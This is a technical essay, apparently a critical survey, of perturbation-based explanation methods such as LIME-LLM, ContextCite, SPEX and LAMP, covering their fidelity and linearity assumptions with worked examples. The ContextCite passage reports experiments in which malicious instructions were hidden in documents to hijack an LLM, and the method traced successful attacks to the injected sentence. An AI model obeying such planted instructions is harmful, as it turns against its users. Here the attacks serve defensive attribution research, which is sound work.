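LIME-LLM has the best ROC-AUC on every dataset, but it leads in PR-AUC only on CoLA and is behind SHAP on SST-2. Mihaila and colleagues attribute the weaker PR-AUC results to infilling, which spreads importance over whole phrases, while the annotators marked few words. With 50 texts per dataset, LIME-LLM's lead of 0.016 over Integrated Gradients on SST-2 is probably not meaningful.

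They report a 135% improvement over LIME on CoLA, which they attribute to broken sentences providing no signal there. But rankings without signal would score about 0.5, and LIME scores 0.255. Reversing LIME's rankings would score 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, better than every method in the table. Something systematic must be causing LIME to rank the marked words last. The cause could be the sign of the coefficients. If they count towards "acceptable", the words that make a sentence unacceptable come last.

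The kernel width is also puzzling. Mihaila and colleagues give LIME's default as 0.75, but Mardaoui and Garreau report that the text version uses 25, with distances multiplied by 100. If the software ran at 0.75 on that scale, deleting one word in twenty would reduce a perturbation's weight to 0.3%, and deleting two would reduce it to almost zero. I would not rely on the size of the improvement over LIME until someone has confirmed which width the experiments used.

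LLiMe's result on HateXplain is weak evidence too. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the posts, probably because safety filters blocked toxic paraphrases. If the average leaves those posts out, it covers about seven posts. LLiMe was also much slower, taking 11 hours and 3,550 LLM calls for the 150 texts. LIME-LLM gets all 20 perturbed texts for an input from a single prompt, so it needed only 150 calls, which took 58 minutes.

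### Agreement with people is not fidelity

Suppose a classifier flags a post because of a hashtag that is common in hateful posts, but annotators mark a slur as the reason. A faithful explanation names the hashtag and so scores badly against the annotations, while a method that names the slur scores well even if it uses no information from the classifier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise against testing faithfulness with human judgements or human labels, because these measure plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Restricting the test to correct predictions doesn't solve this, because a classifier can be right for reasons no annotator would give.

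An LLM can match the human reference without any access to the classifier. Mihaila and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark the important words in their development data. Against small hand-labelled sets, it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.69 on SST-2 and at least 0.81 on CoLA. They then used data labelled this way to refine LIME-LLM's prompts. The paper is inconsistent about the test labels. According to the main text, two people labelled the texts independently, but according to the appendix, they checked labels that an LLM had generated.

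An earlier experiment suggests that fluency alone may not explain the gains. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) used BERT to replace the words that LIME removes. This improved LIME's results on tests that remove the top-ranked words and retrain the classifier, but not its agreement with human annotations. LIME-LLM uses a stronger language model, sets a target class for each text and aims its masks at important words, and any of these differences could contribute to its gains.

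The prediction gap would not need human labels but, as with numbers, it favours rankings built with the same kind of perturbation. Pham and colleagues compared deleting a single word with replacing it using BERT's suggestions. On SST-2, deletion did best when the test deleted words, and replacement did best when the test replaced them. A fair test of LIME-LLM would need to report results for both deletion and replacement.

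### The writer chooses the neighbourhood

Deletion changes each word in a known way, but with infill, a coefficient compares the original word with whatever the LLM wrote in its place. Suppose the LLM may replace only "film" in "a great film", which scores 0.9. A neutral infill might be "a great story", which also scores 0.9, and a boundary infill might be "a great disappointment", which scores 0.1. The average score with "film" replaced is 0.5, so "film" gets an importance of 0.4. That importance reflects the possible replacements, since "film" itself added nothing to the score.

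The opposite error occurs when a word is easy to guess from context. BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98 in "a good stepping stone". If a classifier scored the sentence 0.9 with "stepping" and 0.5 with anything else, the average over BERT's suggestions would be 0.892, and "stepping" would get almost no credit. Pham and colleagues found that the credit given to such words stayed near zero even after they randomised the classifier's weights. LIME-LLM's ban on synonyms guards against this error in boundary infill but not in neutral infill.

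The choice of masks can also shape the ranking. In a hypothetical example, every neutral text scores 0.9 and every boundary text 0.1, as the LLM intended. Word A is replaced in eight of the ten boundary texts and two of the ten neutral ones, so the average score is 0.74 when A is kept and 0.26 when it is replaced. Word B is replaced in five of each, so its two averages are equal. A then ranks above B largely because the masks selected it more often in boundary texts. The classifier affects this ranking only by determining whether the rewrites get their intended scores, and it may be easy to change a sentence's class by rewriting its strongest words, whatever the classifier relies on.

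McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, found that texts written by an LLM to change a BERT classifier's prediction were natural but often failed to change it. When a LIME-LLM rewrite fails this way, it still gives the surrogate a correct data point, because the surrogate is fitted to f's actual output, but the surrogate has fewer examples from the other class.

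The choice of writer affected the results more than the choice of weights did. These are ROC-AUC scores for LIME-LLM with three writers, and then with Claude and two simpler kernels:

| Version | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.681 | 0.626 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.544 |
| Claude, shared words only | 0.655 | 0.611 | 0.622 |
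| Claude, embeddings only | 0.697 | 0.599 | 0.587 |

Switching the model that writes the perturbed texts changes the score by up to 0.11, while switching the kernel changes it by at most 0.04. Mihaila and colleagues say that the combined kernel consistently improves the results, but it scores highest only on HateXplain. They did not vary the masks. Running LIME-LLM with random masks, and on a classifier with randomised weights, would show how much of the ranking comes from which words the LLM treats as important.

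### RoPE-LIME: a different measure of closeness

Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, keep deletion but change how perturbations are weighted. They represent words by a language model's internal vectors, including rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode a word's position by rotating its vector. The distance between two texts is roughly how far the vectors of one must move to reach their nearest counterparts in the other. A perturbation at distance D has weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is the median distance in the sample.

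Setting σ this way removes a free parameter, but it doesn't determine how local the explanation is. The median perturbation always has a weight of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, so the kernel widens if the sampler deletes more words.

Picov and Goru also use a small open model to explain a closed LLM's answer. The closed LLM answers once, and the open model then measures how the likelihood of that fixed answer changes as words are removed from the prompt. The surrogate's target is a divergence, which is zero for the full prompt and never negative, so it shows how much a deletion matters but not whether the deleted word made the answer more or less likely.

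On 50 exam questions with five hand-marked words each, RoPE-LIME with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.563. gSMILE, an earlier version of LIME for LLMs, reached 0.431 with GPT-4o-mini. The two runs differ in model, target and distance, so we can't tell from them whether the new distance helped. The scores again measure agreement with human labels, and RoPE-LIME's explanation describes how Qwen responds to GPT-4o-mini's answer, not what led GPT-4o-mini to give it.

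For longer inputs, Picov and Goru delete sentences in sparse random combinations. On inputs of six to eight sentences, this scored 0.641, against 0.447 for deleting one sentence at a time. They chose the best of several settings using the same data on which they report results, which favours their method. In most of the best settings, the number of perturbations is the number of sentences times a logarithm, so it grows faster than the text, although they describe the growth as logarithmic.

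### When the words are gone but the answer stays

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that removal tests are unreliable when the explained model is an LLM. They criticise checking an LLM's explanation of its own answer by deleting the words the explanation names. They draw on Jacovi and Goldberg, who identified a "linearity assumption" behind such tests, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg said they did not necessarily endorse the assumption.

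Herrewijnen and colleagues say that an LLM may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. It may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed, or answer a question when the necessary information is missing. An unnatural prompt may also trigger a refusal, and synthetic replacements may contain hidden patterns that the LLM uses.

However, answering from memory does not in itself violate independence. If an LLM's output stays at 0.9 whatever words remain, a linear model with a constant of 0.9 and slopes of zero fits it perfectly, and the removal test correctly shows that the output did not depend on those words. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged prediction can be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful.

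Infill has an advantage over deletion in the difficult case where an LLM takes the answer from the prompt if it is there and recalls it otherwise. Suppose a prompt states that Canberra is the capital of Australia and then asks for the capital. Deleting the statement doesn't change the answer, whether or not the LLM used it. Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" in the statement is more informative, because if the answer becomes Sydney, the LLM is drawing on the text.

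An analyst can also test independence instead of assuming it. In the "not bad" example, deleting "not" lowers the score by 0.7 and deleting "bad" lowers it by 0.4. If the two effects were independent, deleting both words would lower the score by 1.1. It falls by only 0.3, and the gap of 0.8 is the interaction. Checking every pair among the ten top-ranked words takes 56 runs, including the original text and the single deletions. Separate scores for the words are justified where the gaps are small, and where they are large the analyst can report the joint effect of a group of words, which requires no assumption of independence. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary between regions of the input space.

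This reply does not solve the problems of refusals and hidden patterns. An analyst can count refusals and report them separately, but patterns in LLM-written text are harder to notice. Having two different LLMs fill the same masks and comparing the resulting rankings would reveal some of these patterns.

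## ContextCite: a linear model of which passages an answer used

Deleting whole sentences from a document usually leaves the remaining text readable, whereas deleting single words often leaves broken sentences. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses sentence deletions to find which parts of a document led an LLM to write a particular statement in its answer. Like LIME, it summarises the results with a linear model.

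ContextCite looks for the sources that caused a statement, which are not always the sources that support it. If an LLM misreads a sentence and draws a false conclusion from it, that sentence caused the conclusion even though nothing in the document supports it. In one test, the small model Phi-3-mini refused to summarise a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York. ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. A sentence that supports an answer can also score near zero if the LLM had already learned the fact in training.

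### From a document to a list of weights

The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the document into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Have the LLM answer the question with the whole document in the prompt, and keep that answer.
3. Draw random subsets of the sources, keeping each source with probability 1/2, and delete the rest.
4. For each subset, measure the probability p that the LLM would write the original answer from the remaining text.
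5. Convert p to log-odds, also known as the logit.
6. Use LASSO to fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sources remain. Its weights are the sources' scores.

The method needs an interface that returns the probability of a given text, because the LLM writes no new answers in step 4. To explain one sentence of the answer, ContextCite uses the probability of that sentence given the sentences before it, and the same runs can be used for every sentence. Conditioning on the earlier sentences can hide a source. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so deleting the birth date from the document may not make the second sentence less likely.

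Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose log-odds because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while a linear model's output can take any value. The effects of separate pieces of evidence are also more likely to add up on this scale. Suppose the odds of an answer are 1 to 400 with neither of two sources, and each source multiplies them by 20. The probability is 0.002 with neither source, 0.048 with one and 0.5 with both. The first source added raises the probability by 0.045 and the second by 0.452, which a linear model of the probability would get badly wrong. Each source raises the log-odds by the same amount, 3.0.

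The disadvantage is that log-odds magnify changes in tiny probabilities. A source that raises the probability from one in 100 million to one in a million gets about the same weight as one that raises it from 1% to 50%.

Sparsity, meaning that only a few sources matter, keeps the number of runs low. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the document had 98 sentences and the fit used only 32 subsets. Ordinary least squares cannot determine 98 weights from 32 outputs. LASSO tends to set most weights to zero, which is a good choice if the answer depends on few sentences.

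A simple case shows why 32 subsets can be enough. Suppose one sentence out of 98 determines whether the answer is likely. Each random subset rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, because whether they were kept or deleted doesn't match whether the answer was likely. After ten subsets, an average of about 0.1 wrong candidates remain. In general, the number of subsets needed grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. Doubling k therefore doubles the number of subsets needed, while doubling the length of the document increases it only slightly.

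The linear model fitted the Antarctica example well. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and deleting both lowered the log-odds by about the sum of the effects of deleting each alone.

### How well the weights predict deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure fidelity in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop is how much the log-probability of the original answer falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed. It resembles the prediction gap for important features (PGI), except that a drop of 2.3 always means the answer became ten times less likely. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the weights together. It is Spearman's rank correlation, across several random subsets of the sources, between the summed weights of the remaining sources and the actual probabilities of the answer.

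The main experiments tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods, which scored sources by the LLM's attention weights, by gradients, by similarity to the answer, or by deleting one source at a time. Using up to 256 subsets could improve the scores further. Smaller experiments with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B gave similar results.

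By construction, no method can beat deleting one source at a time at k = 1, but this takes one run per source. The number of runs that random subsets save therefore depends on the length of the document. Wikipedia articles in the TyDi QA dataset average 166 sentences, so using 32 random subsets takes about a fifth as many runs. News articles in CNN DailyMail average 32 sentences, so using 32 random subsets saves no runs.

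The team also hid malicious instructions in documents and checked whether ContextCite ranked them first when the attack worked. It did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and on Phi-3-mini in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of a small set of computer-optimised ones. The main text reports more than 95% for both handwritten and optimised attacks, which the 90% figure contradicts. These results are useful for security, but the attacks are an easy test of linearity because a single sentence controls the output.

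With individual words as sources, ContextCite still matched or beat the alternatives, but its LDS was lower than with sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because an answer depends on many words at once, or because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

### Replacing the removals with attention

An LLM's attention heads control how much each word draws on the words before it, so their weights might show which sources an answer used without any deletions. Averaging over all heads worked nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, propose a method called AT2, which learns how far to trust each head. A source's score is

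score = Σ θ_h · (attention that head h pays to the source while writing the answer),

where the sum runs over all heads. AT2 learns the coefficients θ_h once per LLM by predicting the effects of random deletions across many examples, then reuses them for new answers.

Training AT2 takes 64,000 runs of the LLM (2,000 examples with 32 deletions each), as many as ContextCite would need to explain 2,000 answers at 32 runs each. Once trained, AT2 produces each explanation in less than half the time of a single LLM run. On both LDS and the top-5 drop, it scored about as well as a separate linear model fitted to each answer using many deletions. Training on a general dataset worked about as well as training on the task itself.

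On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest also improved the LLM's answers more than keeping those chosen by a fit to 32 deletions. AT2 may have done better because it avoids the sampling error of a new fit for every answer. However, it requires the LLM's attention weights, while ContextCite requires only probabilities.

AT2 keeps the linearity assumption. Its attention weights come from the full prompt, but it still predicts the effect of deleting several sources by adding up their scores. Its training target and LDS are both computed from the same kind of random deletions that ContextCite uses.

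### Half the document at a time

ContextCite keeps each source with probability 1/2, so a typical subset lacks about half the document. With 98 sentences, a subset usually lacks between 39 and 59 of them, and fewer than one subset in 10,000 lacks under 30. The original prompt, which lacks none, is far outside this range. LIME gives more weight to texts that resemble the input, but ContextCite weights all subsets equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the surrogate global in the ContextCite paper. Its neighbourhood is the set of all subsets, and the method assumes that the log-odds are linear across that entire set.

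With enough subsets and no LASSO penalty, each weight equals the average change in log-odds from adding that source to a random selection of the others. Game theorists call this the Banzhaf value. SHAP averages the same kind of change but gives every subset size equal weight. The case in which all 97 other sentences are present therefore has a weight of 1/98 in SHAP, but only 1/2⁹⁷ in the Banzhaf value. As a result, ContextCite's weights contain almost no direct information about the effect of deleting one sentence from the full document the LLM read.

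If the log-odds are a weighted sum over the sentences present, a sentence has the same weight in a half-empty document as in the full one. Otherwise, its weight can describe its role in a half-empty document better than its role in the real one. Deletion can also change what the remaining sentences mean. The ContextCite paper gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. Under uniform deletion, half of the subsets that keep the last sentence lose the one before it.

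The paper also compares ContextCite with KernelSHAP, which gives most weight to subsets that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing. ContextCite found more influential sources, especially with few subsets. This supports uniform deletion as a way to find important sources from few subsets, but the comparison does not test whether the sources' effects still add up when half the document is missing.

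### Two sources, and two ways to need them

Suppose an answer depends on two sources, A and B. Rescale the log-odds so that 1 means the answer is likely and 0 means it is unlikely. Either the answer needs both sources (AND), or one of them is enough (OR). Uniform deletion produces the four subsets equally often, and the best linear fit is:

| Sources kept | AND: score | AND: linear fit | OR: score | OR: linear fit |
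|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

A and B each get a weight of 0.5 in both the AND and OR cases. For AND, the squared errors add up to 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.75, so R² is 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 2/3. OR gives the same numbers. The LDS is 0.82 in both cases, which a user could easily take for a good fit.

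The ranking therefore cannot show whether two sources are complementary or redundant, which matters to a reader who wants to check the answer. An error in either source undermines an answer that needs both, but if the sources are redundant, correcting one will not change the answer.

If the answer is likely when exactly one of the two sources is present (exclusive-or), both weights are 0 and R² is 0. The same happens if the answer is likely when both or neither are present. This second pattern is more plausible, because the LLM generated the answer with both sources in its context. Two sentences that each reverse a verdict could produce it. The ranking would then omit both sentences, although deleting either one changes the answer.

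Larger groups make the problem worse. If m sources all contain the same sufficient fact, each has an effect only when the other m − 1 are missing, so its weight is 1/2^(m−1), and R² is m/(2^m − 1). The weight and R² are the same if the answer needs all m sources.

| Sources in the group | Weight of each | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

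With ten copies of a fact, only one subset in 1,024 lacks them all. There is a 97% chance that each of 32 subsets contains at least one copy, in which case the answer stays likely throughout and every copy gets a weight of about zero. The ContextCite paper predicts that linearity will fail when many sources repeat the same information, and it recommends testing the fit on a few held-back subsets. With ten copies, however, the answer would almost certainly stay likely in those subsets too.

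ContextCite's evidence for sparsity has a related gap. The paper counted a source as relevant if deleting it alone changed the answer's probability by a factor of at least two. Deleting only one of two redundant sources changes nothing, so neither would count as relevant.

Deleting single sources and then pairs from the full document, as in the "not bad" example, can distinguish AND from OR. Deleting A alone lowers the score by 1 under AND but leaves it unchanged under OR, where the score falls only if both sources are deleted. The surrogate's prediction for the full document also helps distinguish them, because it is too low under AND (0.75) and too high under OR (1.25). In a real document, LASSO's shrinkage and other interactions would make this difference less clear.

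### Finding the interactions that matter

Another solution is to add interactions to the surrogate. Code each source as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is missing. Then the three examples become exact formulas:

AND = 1/4 + A/4 + B/4 + AB/4

OR = 3/4 + A/4 + B/4 − AB/4

XOR = 1/2 − AB/2

A coefficient of 1/4 here corresponds to a weight of 0.5 above, because going from −1 to +1 is a step of 2. The AB term is positive for AND, where the sources complement each other, and negative for OR, where they are redundant. The A, B and AB terms each account for a third of the variance, so dropping AB leaves an R² of 2/3.

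Any function that depends only on which sources are present can be written as a formula of this kind, called its Fourier transform, with one coefficient for each possible group of sources. The number of groups quickly becomes too large to list, and 100 sources already form about 79 million groups of up to five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them by assuming that only a few coefficients are large.

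SPEX chooses its deletions in a pattern that sorts the coefficients into 256 bins, each with a value equal to the sum of its coefficients. If large coefficients are rare, many bins contain only one large coefficient. To identify the group of features that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the measurement with certain features flipped between kept and deleted. The coefficient changes sign when the flip affects an odd number of features in its group. Flipping one feature at a time would identify the group but would take 100 repeats for 100 features. SPEX instead uses an error-correcting code from digital communications to choose a few dozen flips whose pattern of signs identifies groups of up to about five features, even with some noise. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found, which can leave a single large coefficient in other bins, and repeats the search.

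Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 random deletions per input, with words or sentences as features. For long inputs, SPEX was up to about 20% more faithful than methods that score each feature separately. On a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. A linear ranking could not have shown this interaction, even if it had placed the same three sentences at the top.

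They also changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" in 92.1% of runs. Using SPEX, they found a negative interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features, and its formula gives roughly 38,000 for 1,000. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about tenfold by also assuming that strong interactions come with strong effects of their parts. If A, B and C interact, then A with B, or A alone, probably matters too. On two tasks, the paper took the groups of features with the strongest coefficients SPEX found and left out one feature at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups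 were also among the strongest. That evidence comes from 20 inputs per task and two relatively small models, a sentiment classifier and an image-caption model, so it may not carry over to LLMs that generate text.

ProxySPEX deletes features at random, as ContextCite does, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. A tree that splits on whether A is present and then on whether B is present can represent "A AND B" exactly. ProxySPEX converts each tree into a Fourier formula, adds up the formulas, and keeps the largest coefficients. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fidelity of the full set.

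Butler and colleagues compared the methods at between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n runs, where n is the number of features:

| Method | Runs for 100 features | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | One weight per source |
| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 | Weights and interactions, through trees |
| SPEX | About 20,000 | Weights and interactions, through a designed pattern |

ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a LASSO fit without interactions. The LASSO's R² levelled off as the number of runs grew, while ProxySPEX's kept rising. We would expect this plateau if the model is not additive, because more data reduces sampling error but does not add the missing interaction terms. SPEX became competitive with the LASSO only at the larger budgets, so with a few thousand runs or fewer, the linear fit can be the better choice of those two.

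The shortcut fails on exclusive-or because a tree normally chooses its first split by how much that split alone improves the fit, and neither A nor B improves it alone. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do poorly when large interactions occur without smaller ones. SPEX does not need the smaller interactions, but it fails if there are too many large coefficients to separate.

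The gains in R² also apply to the same neighbourhood as ContextCite's weights, since both teams score their surrogates on random deletions sampled from all possible subsets. A higher R² there does not guarantee a better account of what happens when one sentence is deleted from the full document. When Butler and colleagues tested deletion from the full input, jointly removing the features ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those the LASSO chose, so in their experiments the interactions were informative near the input as well.

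### MExGen: from paragraphs down to words

MExGen (Paes, Wei and colleagues, ACL 2025) adapts LIME and SHAP to long inputs and generated text. According to Kang and colleagues, it first scores large units such as paragraphs, then smaller ones such as sentences or words, without explicitly computing interactions. For a document with ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, scoring the paragraphs and then only the sentences in the top two requires 30 scores instead of 100.

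This saves runs, but an error in the first stage can carry over to the next. If five paragraphs state the same fact, a linear fit with uniform deletion gives each a weight of 0.06. A less important paragraph with no duplicates could rank above all five, and the method might then never examine the sentences that contain the fact. Combining the duplicates into one unit would avoid this, but the analyst would have to find them first.

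A linear model predicts a number, so the generated text must also be converted to one. ContextCite uses the probability of the original answer. Kang and colleagues mention similarity between text embeddings as an alternative and cite Paes and colleagues for an overview. An analyst can use similarity even when an interface returns only text, by having the LLM answer again from each shortened document and comparing the new answer with the original. The ranking then depends on the similarity measure as well as the LLM. For example, if deleting a sentence changes "the drug is safe" to "the drug is not safe", the embedding may change only slightly.

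Paes and colleagues also compared MExGen with LLMs' explanations of their own answers and reported that MExGen was more faithful. A test that scores explanations by deleting text favours methods built on deletion. One advantage of a self-explanation over a list of weights is that it can express that either of two paragraphs would have been enough. The analyst can check this by deleting each paragraph alone and then both.

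## LAMP: fitting a linear model to an LLM's stated reasons

*LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear surrogate to an LLM that classifies texts, using the LLM's own stated reasons. The surrogate's features are the importance weights that the LLM gives those reasons, so the linearity assumption concerns how the LLM's reported probability changes when someone edits the weights. LAMP, short for Local Attribution Mapping Probe, needs only the LLM's written replies, whereas ContextCite needs the probability of a given text.

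### From a list of reasons to a surrogate

For a film review, the procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the LLM for the probability that the review is positive and for five factors behind its answer, each with an importance weight. Repeat this ten times to collect 50 factors.
2. Have the LLM merge the 50 factors into five, then ask it for the weights of those five.
3. Make 50 jittered copies of the weights.
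4. Send the review back with the same five factors and one jittered set of weights per prompt, and record the probability that the LLM writes down.
5. Fit a linear model from the weights to the probabilities by ordinary least squares.

The surrogate's coefficients can rank the factors differently from the LLM's stated weights, even if the LLM follows those weights perfectly. Suppose one factor supports a positive label with weight a = 0.8, another opposes it with weight b = 0.2, and the LLM reports p = a/(a + b) = 0.8. Raising a by 0.1 increases p to 0.818, while raising b by 0.1 lowers it to 0.727. The slopes at the starting point are 0.2 for a and −0.8 for b, so the factor with the smaller stated weight has a slope four times as large in magnitude.

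The coefficients also depend on the form of the jitter. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by 1 + ε, but their derivation of the radius adds noise of equal width to every weight. If the regression uses ε as its predictor, each coefficient is the slope times the weight. In this example, the coefficients are 0.16 and −0.16, which tie in magnitude. The slope and this product differ in the same way as a coefficient and a contribution.

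### How far to move the weights

Chen and colleagues derive the jitter's radius δ from a formula for the surrogate's error, instead of leaving it to the user as LIME does with its kernel width. Each weight moves by a random amount between −δ and δ. The average of the curvature term ½ΔᵀHΔ over that box is Tr(H)·δ²/6, where Tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives along each weight. They square this, replace Tr(H)² with ‖H‖², the sum of all squared entries of H, and add a term for noise of variance σ² in the LLM's replies:

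error = ‖H‖²δ⁴/36 + σ²/(nδ^d),

where n is the number of perturbations and d the number of factors. The curvature term grows with δ and the noise term shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives ‖H‖²δ³/9 = dσ²/(nδ^(d+1)), and so

δ* = (9dσ² / (n‖H‖²))^(1/(4+d)).

With d = 5, n = 50, σ² = 0.01 and ‖H‖² = 4, δ* = 0.00225^(1/9) ≈ 0.51. Quadrupling the curvature, so that ‖H‖² = 64, reduces δ* only to 0.37. A radius of 0.51 around a weight of 0.5 covers the whole 0-to-1 scale, so the neighbourhood is hardly local.

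Replacing Tr(H)² with ‖H‖² is meant to give an upper bound, but it leaves out a factor of d. If H has 2 in each of its five diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, Tr(H)² is 100 and ‖H‖² is 20. With the factor restored, the two radii become 0.42 and 0.31.

The noise term is a bigger problem because it assumes that the data are spread over the whole space and the analyst keeps only the points inside a window. In five dimensions, halving the window leaves 1/32 of the points. But when an analyst draws all n perturbations inside the radius, halving δ removes none of them. The variance of the estimated level at the centre is then about σ²/n whatever δ is, and the formula would give zero as the best radius.

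The box needs some width, because the slopes become noisier as it narrows. With all n points inside the box, each slope has variance 3σ²/(nδ²), so the standard error in the example is 0.05 at δ = 0.51 and 0.24 at δ = 0.1. Curvature does not bias the slopes, because its effects on opposite sides of a symmetric box cancel. The bias starts with the third derivatives and grows as δ². The δ that best balances squared bias against variance scales as the sixth root of σ²/n, as in the cubic example for LIME, regardless of the number of factors.

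Chen and colleagues also used δ* to discard points they had already drawn, which is closer to the setting the formula describes. R² rose in all twelve combinations of LLM and dataset, by between 0.012 and 0.161. However, the smaller samples increased the reported variance by at most 8.7%, so they discarded at most about 8% of the points. Cutting the volume of a five-dimensional box by 8% narrows it by less than 2%. For GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews, the reported variance did not increase, so they discarded no points, yet R² still rose by 0.029. That gain must have come from something else, perhaps a fresh draw of perturbations.

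### How well the linear model fits

The experiments covered film reviews (IMDb), harmless prompts that sound harmful (Pseudo-Harmful) and texts that may contain hate speech (HateBenchSet). For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran LIME on the same LLMs by masking words, again with the reported probability as the output. These are the R² values, LAMP first and LIME second:

| LLM | IMDb | Pseudo-Harmful | HateBenchSet |
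|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.17 / 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.25 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 / 0.40 | 0.21 / 0.40 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.21 |

LIME has the higher R² in seven of the twelve cells and LAMP in three. The comparison is loose because more features make a high R² easier to reach, and LIME can choose among many words while LAMP has five factors.

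Even with only five factors, LAMP's linear fit would have some R² by chance. If the reported probabilities were pure noise, fitting five slopes to 50 points would give an average R² of 5/49 ≈ 0.10 on those same points. GPT-4.1-mini's 0.42 is well above that. The HateBenchSet values of 0.16 to 0.23 are much less impressive if they were computed on the fitted points.

An R² of 0.42 leaves 58% of the variance unexplained but doesn't separate noise from curvature. Repeating the same prompt would help by measuring the noise. Suppose the reported probability has a standard deviation of 0.05 when nothing changes and 0.06 when the weights change. Noise then makes up 0.0025/0.0036 = 69% of the variance, so no surrogate could be expected to exceed an R² of 0.31 on new perturbations, and a linear fit that reached 0.30 would capture nearly all the predictable variance. If repeated prompts always returned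 the same number, a linear fit with an R² of 0.30 would miss most of the LLM's response to the weights.

The quadratic fit that Chen and colleagues use to estimate curvature could help further distinguish the two. If adding squares and products of the weights predicts fresh perturbations much better than the weights alone, the surface is curved. The perturbations must be fresh because a full quadratic in five factors has 20 coefficients besides the constant. Fitted to 50 points of pure noise, it would average an R² of 20/49 ≈ 0.41 on those same points, about as high as LAMP's best linear fit. But a quadratic that predicts no better would not prove that the surface is linear, since a reported probability that changes in steps of 0.05 is neither linear nor quadratic.

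Chen and colleagues attribute the low R² values mainly to the flatness of the LLM's response near 0 and 1, where small changes to the weights barely move the reported probability. In every combination of LLM and dataset, R² was lower in these tails than for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. For GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews, it was 0.39 in the tails and 0.59 in the middle range.

However, flatness lowers R² only if some noise or rounding error stays the same size while the slopes shrink. Without noise, a linear surface that rises by only 0.001 per unit of weight still has an R² of 1, because the explained variance and the total variance shrink together. Noise or rounding error of constant size is plausible for numbers an LLM writes out as text, and repeating the prompts could confirm it.

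They also applied the Harvey–Collier test, which fits the linear model to the first few points, predicts the next point, adds it to the fit and continues. Prediction errors that average clearly above or below zero are evidence against linearity. The test did not reject linearity for 466 of 529 surrogates, or about 94% after they set aside 34 with an R² of zero. But the test detects curvature reliably only if the analyst first sorts the points along the direction in which the surface might bend. In random order, points above and below the fitted plane are mixed together, so their errors tend to cancel. They do not mention sorting the points, and with this much noise the test could easily miss moderate curvature even if they did sort them.

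Surrogates with five merged factors scored better than surrogates with all 50 on BIC, which rewards fit and penalises extra coefficients. Chen and colleagues infer that the decision surface has few dimensions. But if both surrogates used 50 perturbations, the larger one had more coefficients than data points, and its poor score would be weak evidence about the surface.

### Rewritten reviews

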